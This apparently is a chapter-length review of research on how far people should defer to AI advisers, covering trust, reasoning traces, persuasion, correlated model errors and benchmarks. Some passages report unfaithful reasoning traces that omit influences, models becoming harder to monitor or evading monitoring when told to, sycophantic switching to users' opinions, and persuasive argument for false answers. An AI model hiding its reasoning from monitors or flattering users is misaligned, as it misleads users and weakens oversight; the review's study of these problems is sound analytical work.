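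Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and "is lost rather than gained". The high start is well supported, but it is less clear that a good record adds nothing. In the fourth experiment, reliance on the AI with a perfect record rose from 83 to 90 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant, but the high starting point left little room for improvement. The researchers afterwards made a fairer comparison, which showed a rise from 74 to 90 per cent.

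### Older research on advice from algorithms

Before chatbots, psychologists studied how people treat advice from statistical formulas, and reached two conclusions that seem to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people avoid an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 such predictions and saw the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus.

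The model was more accurate, but people who had watched it were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat them. Confidence in the model averaged 2.5 on a five-point scale among people who had watched only the model, and 3.0 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then told all of them that the answer was 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Some heard that this figure came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Everyone then guessed again, and the researchers calculated:

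weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who changes her estimate from 143 to 153 pounds after being advised 163 has moved halfway to the advice, so her weight on advice is 50 per cent. The average was 45 per cent when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30 per cent when they thought it came from people.

Logg and colleagues reconcile the two findings by pointing out that, in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than they chose a human. People apparently expect a lot from an algorithm until they see it err. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), they may then abandon it because those expectations were inflated, or because they doubt that it can learn from its mistakes. In the chatbot experiments, people also relied heavily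 on the chatbot at first, and less once they learned of errors.

Not everyone starts with high expectations of algorithms. People choosing between a human and an algorithm in *In Praise of Computation* were about equally divided, and many did not change their minds when they learned more about the algorithm. Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. But in the study by Jones and colleagues, participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than the others.

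The older and newer studies also concern different mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people abandoned an imperfect adviser that performed better than they did. The chatbots in the newer studies were either never wrong while participants were learning about them, or wrong at least half the time. Neither set of experiments shows how people would treat a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten.

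### When the answer never arrives

All the results without feedback come from students at one American university. The researchers didn't pay them for right answers, and the five conversations took place in one session. In the first experiment, the average conversation lasted little more than a minute. Someone who uses a chatbot for months might catch it contradicting itself, or might grow attached to it. The models were also arguing for assigned answers, and an adviser that was wrong by mistake might be more or less persuasive.

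People's own knowledge gives them some protection from bad advice on everyday subjects, so questions that most people get wrong are a poor guide to how they handle it. Such questions are a better guide to deep uncertainty, where people's judgement may be no better than chance and their agreement with an adviser is little evidence that it is reliable.

In many cases, feedback comes late or is hard to interpret. A man who follows a chatbot's advice on a job application and is turned down can't tell whether the advice was to blame. Even clear feedback may be too rare. Suppose a user checks one answer in twenty. If the adviser is always wrong, she will find out at her first check, but if it is wrong one time in ten, she will get about 200 answers on average before a check reveals a mistake.

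Nobody can check a chatbot's answer to a question such as whether there is an afterlife. If people behave as these students did, they will keep relying on the chatbot about as much as they did at first, whether or not it is reliable. They may resist its advice more on religion or morals, where many already hold firm views, but the experiments did not cover those subjects.

An obvious remedy is to test the adviser on questions with known answers, as Cooke does with experts, and rely on it elsewhere if it does well, but in the third experiment passing such a test made the adviser more persuasive when it was wrong. Participants who got feedback from the adviser with the perfect record had in effect tested it. When it then argued for a false answer, 67 per cent of them gave up a right one, compared with 38 per cent of those who had met the same adviser but never learned that it had been right.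 The participants could at least find out afterwards that it had misled them.

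## Whether seeing a machine's reasoning helps people judge it

People who consult a chatbot seldom find out whether its answer was right, but many chatbots now show some of the reasoning that supposedly led to it. This looks like a better reason for trust than most human advisers can offer. A patient hears only what her doctor decides to tell her, whereas a reasoning trace seems to record every step towards the answer, including mistakes and corrections. A reader who finds the reasons good could accept the conclusion without deferring to anybody.

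Seeing a machine's reasoning helps people judge its answer only if the reasoning shown is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. Readers also need to be able to tell from that reasoning whether the answer is right.

### Planting a hint

A language model's answer results from billions of calculations, so researchers cannot find its cause just by looking through them. Instead, they introduce a cause and check whether it appears in the model's written reasoning. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the written reasoning should mention the hint if it is faithful.

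In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues used this test on two models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not a sign of a complete one. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, the trace mentioned the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of these cases. This rate depended more on who built the model and how they trained it than on its size.

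These percentages are less exact than they look. They depend on how researchers decide whether a passing reference to the hint counts, and Young found that three ways of deciding gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same cases. Some answers may also change because any added text can tip a close choice, and in such cases a trace that doesn't mention the hint isn't leaving anything out.

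Even so, the differences between models matter to a reader who sees nothing suspicious in a trace. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the user's stated opinion swayed the answer. If the model's traces mention such an influence 90 per cent of the time, a trace that doesn't mention it lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If they mention it only 40 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 13 per cent. Across Young's 12 models, traces mentioned hints that invited the model to agree with somebody 53.9 per cent of the time, one of the lowest rates. People who ask a chatbot about faith or marriage often say what they think first, which may give it this kind of hint.

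The test works because the experimenter knows which influence to look for. A woman who asks a model whether to leave her husband doesn't know what might have influenced the answer, so she can't check whether the model's stated reasoning leaves it out.

Developers also monitor traces to catch a model doing something harmful. Even an incomplete trace can reveal such behaviour, but this use is becoming less dependable too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, said the new model was harder to monitor than the previous one, though the evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI researchers had helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

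In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. Better models can solve more problems without writing out any steps, which leaves less to read, and some kinds of training make models better at controlling what their reasoning traces contain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these two abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor.

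### What readers do with a trace

A faithful trace would still be of little use to readers who can't tell good reasoning from bad. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether traces help people judge answers to problems they mostly can't solve themselves. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited people who had finished high school. Each participant saw DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

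The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. The summary matters because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something similar instead of the raw trace. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards, so they could not describe how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer.

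| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
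| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' table, people who saw a trace accepted 14.6 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation. The abstract calls both traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", on the grounds that people accepted more answers whether or not they were right, but the table doesn't support this for traces.

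The claim fits the one-sided argument a little better, since people who read one accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. But even there, acceptance of right answers rose more.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The arguments left overall acceptance at 57.3 per cent but shifted it from wrong answers towards right ones. But people who saw the full trace judged just as many answers correctly. Among participants who said they couldn't solve a problem, those who saw the trace did slightly better, with 58.9 per cent of their judgements correct, compared with 56.7 per cent for those who saw two-sided arguments and 46.7 per cent for those who saw no explanation.

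All these differences are uncertain. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so the 6.6-point lead in accuracy over no explanation has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 7.3-point drop on wrong answers with two-sided arguments has a margin of about 14. The real margins are wider, because each person made eight judgements and these were probably not independent. Traces and one-sided arguments both led people to accept more right answers. These two effects are slightly larger than their margins, and no others are.

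The study gives clearer evidence that feeling helped by a trace is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. People accepted 87 per cent of answers when they said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, and 36 per cent when they said it hadn't. The published figures imply that about 55 per cent of the answers with "helpful" traces were right, compared with about 44 per cent of the others. Feeling helped was therefore some indication that an answer was right, but a much weaker one than people's acceptance rates suggest. People rated the one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although a different model had written them afterwards.

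Whether a trace or a two-sided argument is better for readers also depends on how often the adviser is right. Suppose that people went on accepting right and wrong answers at the rates in the table:

| | Adviser right 90% of the time | Adviser right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements correct with full trace | 72% | 49% |
| Judgements correct with arguments for and against | 66% | 55% |

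Reasoning traces help more when the machine is a good adviser because they make people more likely to accept its answers, while two-sided arguments make people more likely to reject its answers and so help more when it is a bad one. People who knew whether the adviser was good or bad could do even better by accepting or rejecting all its answers. Under deep uncertainty they don't know, so they can't tell which type of explanation would help them more.

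### Agreeing with the reasons but not the advice

On moral questions people can't mark an answer right or wrong, but they can still like or dislike the reasons for it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For a parent who put family first, the three replies would be:

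- Turn the promotion down, because being there is how you care for your children.
- Turn it down, because that leaves you free for a bigger offer later.
- Take it, because the money will help you care for your children.

When asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision, participants chose the one that shared only their reasons 40 per cent of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31 per cent of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29 per cent of the time. Perhaps they wanted to hear the best case for the other side in terms they cared about. However, Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have chosen an adviser classed as disagreeing with them because they actually agreed with its decision.

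The preference disappeared when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks. Participants also refused all the advisers more often when the advisers would have more power, in 38 per cent of choices about whom to let act for them compared with 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult. The experiment measured which adviser people would choose, not whether they followed the advice. But it suggests that people treat shared reasons as a sign that an adviser is worth hearing. A chatbot can easily imitate that sign, because it can argue for almost any decision from almost any value.

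### Less trust, the same reliance

Showing people where an answer is weak can lower their trust without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 scientists and engineers at NASA to correct drafts that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. They used a chatbot with ordinary source citations for one draft and, for the other, a tool that split the chatbot's answers into separate claims, matched each claim to evidence in the papers and marked those that had none. The tool is more useful for checking than a reasoning trace because it leads the reader to a source outside the model.

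After using the tool, participants' trust in the model averaged 3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 after using ordinary citations. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft people left alone:

reliance = 1 − (words changed ÷ length of the longer version)

The averages were 0.75 with the tool and 0.73 without it, a difference well within chance. A study of 26 people could easily miss a moderate effect, and participants had only about 20 minutes for each draft and found the tool harder to use. Still, the result is relevant to the common situation where someone suspects a text contains mistakes but doesn't have time to rewrite it.

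Most chatbot users get little help with checking answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's answer. Of the answers that contained something checkable, 31.9 per cent appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3 per cent gave a web address. Users questioned or disputed fewer than three in ten of these answers. When users were looking for information, a visible reasoning trace was more strongly associated with disputing the answer than with asking for evidence. A trace may give people something to argue with, but the association could also arise because people who see traces ask harder questions or use different chatbots.

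### When anyone can argue well

Levy warned that people who judge experts by how well they argue will be won over by trained debaters. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

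An argument can persuade someone to donate without being true. In a larger study with almost 77,000 participants, published in Science in 2025, Hackenburg and others found that the methods that made language models more persuasive about politics also tended to make their factual claims less accurate.

A good argument is evidence of expertise only if experts are more likely than others to produce one. Suppose that 80 per cent of experts on copper corrosion can write three convincing pages about it, but only 10 per cent of impostors can. Such pages then multiply the odds that the writer is an expert by 8. If everyone can get them from a chatbot, they leave the odds unchanged.

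Being persuaded by a chatbot is similarly weak evidence that it is right. Jones and colleagues' models persuaded people 81 per cent of the time when they argued for the truth and 71 per cent when they argued for a falsehood. By Goldman's formula, someone who is persuaded should multiply the odds that the claim is true by only 1.14 (81 ÷ 71), which raises an even chance to 53 per cent.

These figures concern arguments used as evidence that their author can be trusted. People can also use an argument to examine the claim itself, by checking each step or looking up each source. A proof's validity does not depend on whether a mathematician, a fraud or a machine wrote it. But readers can check an argument this way only if they can follow it.

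### Should chatbots show their reasoning at all?

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, want to discourage people from asking chatbots for their reasons. They argue that it is natural to treat a chatbot as something that thinks, because its reasoning trace reads like a person thinking, with phrases about reconsidering the evidence or revising an assumption. People also tend to regard machines as precise and objective, so they come to see the chatbot as a better thinker than themselves and let its judgement replace their own. In one study they cite, some participants saw an AI system's explanation contradict known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

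Lack and colleagues contrast chatbots with a washing machine that always underestimates how long a cycle will take. Its owner soon learns to ignore the display, because she can time the wash. Chatbot users rarely get such a lesson. They may also assume that a chatbot that explains one thing well is competent at everything else, such as helping someone through a mental health crisis.

Better traces would not fully answer this argument, because a trace can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer and readers may still believe that answer. Lack and colleagues would judge AI tools as doctors judge drugs, by whether good trials show that they work, even if nobody knows exactly how. They accept that written reasoning makes models more accurate and helps developers control them, and object only to presenting it to users as an explanation.

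They offer an argument and cite other people's findings, which are mixed, but they ran no experiment of their own. In the medical research they cite, explanations made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. In the exam study, though, people who saw reasoning traces accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. Removing the trace wouldn't necessarily protect users, since they would still see a fluent and confident answer.

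The best reply is that people need reasons to understand why something is true, as well as to decide whom to believe. In Hills's example, Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong but not why. She could learn from a chatbot's arguments even if they had nothing to do with how it produced its own answer. Lack and colleagues' proposal would give her only the answer. Trials can't replace the reasons either, because no trial can test whether eating meat is wrong.

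This reply is strong for a moral argument that Eleanor can follow but weak for a page of chemistry that she can't. Their advice makes most sense in medicine, where patients often can't judge the reasoning and researchers can run the trial. Elsewhere, developers could show users the reasons and also tell them what supports those reasons.

There is some evidence that seeing a machine's reasoning helps people judge it. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), 21 online workers compared pairs of answers, one of which relied on better sources or covered the subject more fully. At first they trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons, often because the worse one was clearer or more practical. After they saw truthful notes about each answer's sources or gaps, the number rose to 165.

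Some of the notes stated outright that an answer had no traceable source, which was a strong hint that it was the worse one. Yet in 135 comparisons the workers still didn't favour the better answer. Several said that sources were irrelevant to subjective questions. Łajewska and Balog could write truthful notes only because they knew what each answer was based on and what it had left out. A note on a chatbot's answer about whether there is an afterlife could name the scripture or philosopher an argument came from, but couldn't show whether the argument was right.

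## Whether the grounds for deference carry over to reasoning machines

A hospital can now buy software that detects some cancers in scans more accurately than doctors do. The software has no medical degree and probably no beliefs, so philosophers disagree about whether a doctor who relies on it is deferring to an authority or reading an instrument.

### Can a machine be an authority?

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees. Lange attributes to Goldman the view that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons, but prefers Jäger's definition. Under that definition, an authority must be in a much better epistemic position than the layperson and be able and prepared to help her, and she must correctly believe that it is. Lange concludes that if today's systems fail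 Goldman's test, the test is wrong, because some of them already seem to serve as authorities.

That argument is weak by itself, since the Azande's poison also served as an authority. Lange's better argument is that some systems have proved more accurate than human experts.

Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini reply in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that expertise requires understanding as well as accuracy, and that AI systems have no understanding. A person who has mastered such a system can, they say, form a "hybrid" with it, and the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. They grant AI by itself only weak authority in certain contexts, according to IBME's *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich.

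Understanding matters most when a case is new. A radiologist who knows how X-rays pass through the body can work out that an unfamiliar metal implant caused a shadow, while a system that has only learned which images go with which diagnoses may label the shadow a tumour. But when the system has been tested on similar patients, a patient does better to rely on whichever of the two is more accurate for such patients.

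Some philosophers compare AI to human experts because laypeople can't see how either reaches a conclusion. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) denies that this similarity entitles AI to the blind trust people give experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) answer that the comparison was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority, not that it is an expert. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

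Boisseau's side has a good point about opacity. One doctor can question another's reasoning, but nobody fully understands what a large neural network has learned. *Of Opaque Oracles* answers that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, without anyone understanding it, provided that trustworthy researchers have tested it properly. This moves the trust from the program to the testers, and it works only where there is something to test the program against.

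Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, object that medicine looks for causes while medical AI finds correlations, so they would treat the AI as one more tool under the authority of medical practice. But medicine doesn't always insist on causes, since doctors also judge drugs by trials, as Lack and colleagues noted.

In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) suggests a way around the argument over definitions. Philosophers can treat an AI system as if it were a human witness, the way scientists use models, without claiming that it means what it says. They can then ask which of the usual reasons for believing a witness apply to it.

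### Lange's four conditions

Lange considers pre-emption for AI, in which a system's answer would replace the user's own reasons. He thinks the usual objections to pre-emption are stronger for machines, though it is tempting when the system is more accurate than the user. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered whatever they know. A system that also selects what they read can hide the signs that it is unreliable. And if the system gives no reasons, a user who discards her own has none left.

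He proposes that users defer to a proven system by default but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations. The table applies the four situations to a question that doctors can check with a biopsy and to one that nobody can check.

| Withhold deference if | Does this scan show a tumour? | Will Onkalo's canisters last 100,000 years? |
|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the system's validated domain | The hospital can compare the patient with those in the trials | It is outside, since nobody has tested forecasts over such a period |
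| There are signs of bias or repeated errors | Biopsies soon reveal mistakes | No mistake about the distant future can come to light in time |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | The hospital can compare the system's record with a radiologist's | Nobody knows which authorities are comparably reliable |
| The user has evidence that the system may have missed | She can add it and ask again, and a biopsy will test the new answer | She can add it and ask again, but nobody can test the new answer |

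The conditions work well for the scan. For Onkalo, the first condition alone rules out deference. Somebody might relax it because the system had correctly predicted corrosion in laboratories. The second condition would then give no protection, because a bad forecaster of the distant future would show no more errors than a good one.

Human advisers also fail the first condition, since no geologist has a tested record over 100,000 years. Lange's account therefore implies that Finland's ministers should not defer to a machine about Onkalo, but it gives them no reason to prefer the regulator.

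Lange calls this a total evidence view, but it looks more like pre-emption with exceptions. If none of the four conditions applies, the user defers, and her own weaker reasons don't affect her answer. Lange also accepts that few current systems would qualify as authorities. The closest are narrow ones, such as medical imaging systems that have been through rigorous clinical trials.

### When machines agree

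A user who wants a second opinion can put her question to another company's model, but models often disagree. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, and on 67 per cent of them some models were right and others wrong. When models agree, the value of their agreement depends on whether their errors are independent, which is Goldman's question.

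Several studies have found that the errors of different language models are not independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

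In the Colombian test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked recent models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert such figures into an equivalent number of independent judges:

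effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × correlation]

For three judges this gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the effective number above 1.8 (1 ÷ 0.56).

As Hossain and colleagues warn, this number doesn't show how often a majority will be right. A standard model of correlated errors, the beta-binomial, gives a better idea of what unanimity is worth. If each judge is right 92 per cent of the time and the two responses start out equally likely to be the better one, the odds in favour of the judges' choice are:

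| Who endorses it | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|
| One judge | 11.5 to 1 |
| Three judges with independent errors | About 1,500 to 1 |
| Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 | About 25 to 1 |

Two extra opinions therefore roughly double the odds, whereas two independent ones would have multiplied them by more than a hundred. On a second set of questions, about safety, the three judges were right 71 per cent of the time on average, but their majority verdict was right only 68 per cent of the time.

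Choosing models from different companies helped little, since the leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. Smaller, openly available models shared far fewer errors with them but made more errors overall. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest comparing how models write. They compressed pairs of models' texts together to measure how many patterns they shared. Pairs that shared fewer patterns also gave the same wrong answers less often on ten tests, although the relationship was fairly weak.

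Agreement between models is much better evidence in some subjects than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers answer questions separately. All four gave the same wrong answer on none of 60 problems from a mathematics competition, 3 per cent of graduate-level science questions and 14 per cent of questions on a general test with ten options each. Models that make different mistakes on a mathematical problem seldom reach the same number, because there are countless possible wrong answers, whereas all models that get a yes/no question wrong give the same answer.

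Unanimity is also less reassuring on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that 13 to 22 per cent of unanimous answers were wrong on three sets of medical questions, and 79 per cent on a much harder set. When the researchers asked again and supplied evidence against the answer, roughly 20 per cent of the wrong answers changed, compared with 4 per cent of the right ones. But an answer that stays the same is only slightly more likely to be right. If 18 per cent of unanimous answers are wrong before this test, about 15 per cent of the answers that don't change are still wrong.

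Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the official answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a science question on which four models all gave the same answer, but the official answer was different. The models may have learned the same misconception, or the official answer may be wrong.

Forecasts are closer to deep uncertainty. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that the errors of three companies' older models had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, and concluded that the models amounted to "a single oracle with noise". He compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike the models were, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcomes. Even two forecasters who each answered 50 or 51 per cent at random would have almost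 perfectly correlated errors by this measure.

### Flattery and developers' interests

Lange lists freedom from "social or economic pressures" among the attractions of AI advisers. A model has no salary or career to protect, but the company that trains it has customers to keep, and Lange himself mentions market pressure to release products quickly. A patient who suspects that her surgeon recommends operations for the money can ask a doctor who won't be paid for operating, but someone who suspects that chatbots are designed to keep people talking may find that every company offering a chatbot has the same interest.

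Training models on people's ratings also rewards flattery. Suppose a model would answer 80 per cent of yes/no questions correctly without knowing the user's opinion, but switches to her stated opinion half the time when the two conflict. It then agrees with her 90 per cent of the time when she is right and 60 per cent of the time when she is wrong. Its agreement therefore multiplies the odds that she is right by only 1.5. If she had not stated her opinion, the same answer would have multiplied them by 4. Its disagreement still divides the odds by 4, because flattery never produces disagreement.

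Users can test a model for flattery without knowing the right answer. A woman deciding whether to leave her husband can ask for advice in two separate conversations, sounding inclined to leave in one and to stay in the other. If the advice follows her inclination both times, she has learned that it is worth little. This test is harder with a priest, who would remember the first conversation. But advice that stays the same may still reflect the developer's views, or a mistake the model makes every time.

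### Benchmarks as credentials

The closest thing a model has to a degree is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The Colombian test is a good example because people outside the AI companies wrote it. Law students and the project's legal team, based at a university in Bogotá, wrote questions in ten areas of law, and specialist lawyers reviewed them. The models answered without internet access.

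The multiple-choice scores ranked the models well but made them look too reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5 per cent on the multiple-choice questions but averaged only 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when it had to write its own answers, and no model did better. Only about half of the laws and rulings that the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong ones or did not exist. Models whose answers seemed most relevant to the question also tended to be less correct, which is a problem for a client who can judge only whether an answer sounds relevant.

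Outside evaluators don't share the developer's interest in a high score, but their work also needs checking. In the Colombian test, one specialist reviewed most areas of law alone. Although reviewers had edited 93 per cent of the questions, one published answer option still read "thirty percent (10%)". Two of the hardest questions depended on a document the models had not received.

Lawyers can find and correct such mistakes because they can look up Colombian law. An examiner who set questions about the year 2100 would have no official answers. She could test whether a model answers questions about the relevant science correctly and reasons consistently, as a university tests a geology student, but a good result would not show whether its forecasts are reliable.

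### Whether a new version inherits a record

A track record seems to be a suitable basis for relying on machines, since people can assess it without knowing how the machines work inside. The philosopher Sam Baron argues that people can appropriately trust a system nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis, such as many past successes. Another philosopher, Fan, thinks opacity rules this out. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. But people who trust an adviser because of its past successes are assuming that it is still the same adviser, and developers keep replacing their models.

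The Colombian results show that an update can improve one skill and not another. GLM 4.6, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, got 79.0 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, and the later GLM 5.2 got 85.6 per cent. Their scores for written answers were almost identical, at 0.387 and 0.389. Someone who had learned how far to rely on the old model's written answers could have relied on the new model's to about the same extent, but could not have known this before the test. Knowing who developed a model isn't much help either. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini's than like those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same developer.

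A new version of a model can take its predecessor's tests within hours, but it may already have seen the answers. Spiro gave his models questions that had resolved as early as 2019, and flagged 27 per cent as probably leaked because all three models were right and almost certain. Without those questions, the best model's Brier score worsened from 0.161 to 0.212. Some of that increase was inevitable, since he had removed questions on which every model did well, and even the human crowd's score worsened from 0.084 to 0.100. How much of a model's success was memory is hard to tell afterwards. Questions about future events, like ForecastBench's, avoid this problem, but they give a useful record only if they resolve before the next version arrives.

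### Proofs that need no trust in the prover

Mathematicians can accept a machine's conclusion without trusting the machine by requiring it to write the proof in Lean, a language that spells out every step so that a small, separate program can check it. If that program works correctly, it will reject any proof with a false step, however unreliable the machine is.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI acknowledged that results without them could contain errors. For those results, mathematicians still have to read the arguments or rely on someone who has.

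After Lean checks a proof, someone who knows the field still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. If the prover has accidentally defined a kind of number that doesn't exist, any claim about all such numbers will pass the check, because there are no counterexamples. Confirming the statement is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, but a layperson must leave it to mathematicians.

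Proof also can't establish facts about the world. Suppose a copper wall is 50 millimetres thick and corrosion never removes more than half a thousandth of a millimetre a year. A program can check by division that the wall will last at least 100,000 years, but it can't check that groundwater in western Finland will never corrode copper any faster. Nor can anyone use it to settle by proof how much a leak in the distant future should matter to people today. Lean could still help with such questions by showing exactly which assumptions a conclusion needs, so that experts could argue about those.

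### Google's proposal

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research say that trustworthy AI advisers must demonstrate competence, be falsifiable and behave in epistemically virtuous ways. They also want technical records of where information comes from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's own resilience. Like Hauswald, they set aside whether machines have justified beliefs and focus on what the machines do.

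The first two requirements are hard to apply under deep uncertainty. A system can demonstrate competence only on questions with known answers. A claim is falsifiable if some observation could show it wrong, but that is little help if the observation is 100,000 years away.

Good conduct is easier to observe. An evaluator can ask about a law that doesn't exist and see whether the model says it can't find one. But good conduct is easy to train for, and a model gives up nothing by sounding modest, unlike a priest who accepts celibacy. Evaluators would need to test the model in situations it doesn't recognise as tests, and even if it is honest in those situations, it can still be wrong.

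Marchal and colleagues also work for a company that sells AI models and would benefit if people accepted its standard of trustworthiness. This conflict of interest doesn't justify rejecting the proposal, but it is a reason to have people outside the company test it.

### Losing the skill to check

All these safeguards need people who can recognise a machine's mistakes. Lange worries that doctors, lawyers and engineers who always defer will lose the skill to spot them. He thinks his own account reduces the danger, because users have to stay alert to his four conditions. But users can only recognise a system's errors or omissions if they still have that skill, and telling them to stay alert won't give them practice.

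More accurate systems make this problem worse. Suppose a radiologist checks a system's readings of 50 scans a day. If the system is wrong about one scan in 50, she has, on average, one mistake to find each day. If it is wrong about one in 5,000, she has one every hundred working days and approves nearly 5,000 correct readings in between.

Novices who rely on AI may never become skilled themselves. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) write that AI now lets novices produce expert-level work, and that the pressure falls mostly on knowledge work rather than on crafts. In an interview quoted in *No, AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, the mathematician Terence Tao compared AI tools to a helicopter that drops people at their destination without the benefits of the journey. A student who gets a checked proof from a machine knows that the theorem is true,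 but she may not learn how to prove the next one.

Experiments can measure how quickly experts lose their skills, and some losses may not matter. If a hospital keeps checking a system's diagnoses against biopsies, it can monitor the system by counting errors, even if the hospital's radiologists have become worse at reading scans. Where no such results are available, expert judgement may be the only check, so losing it would do more harm.

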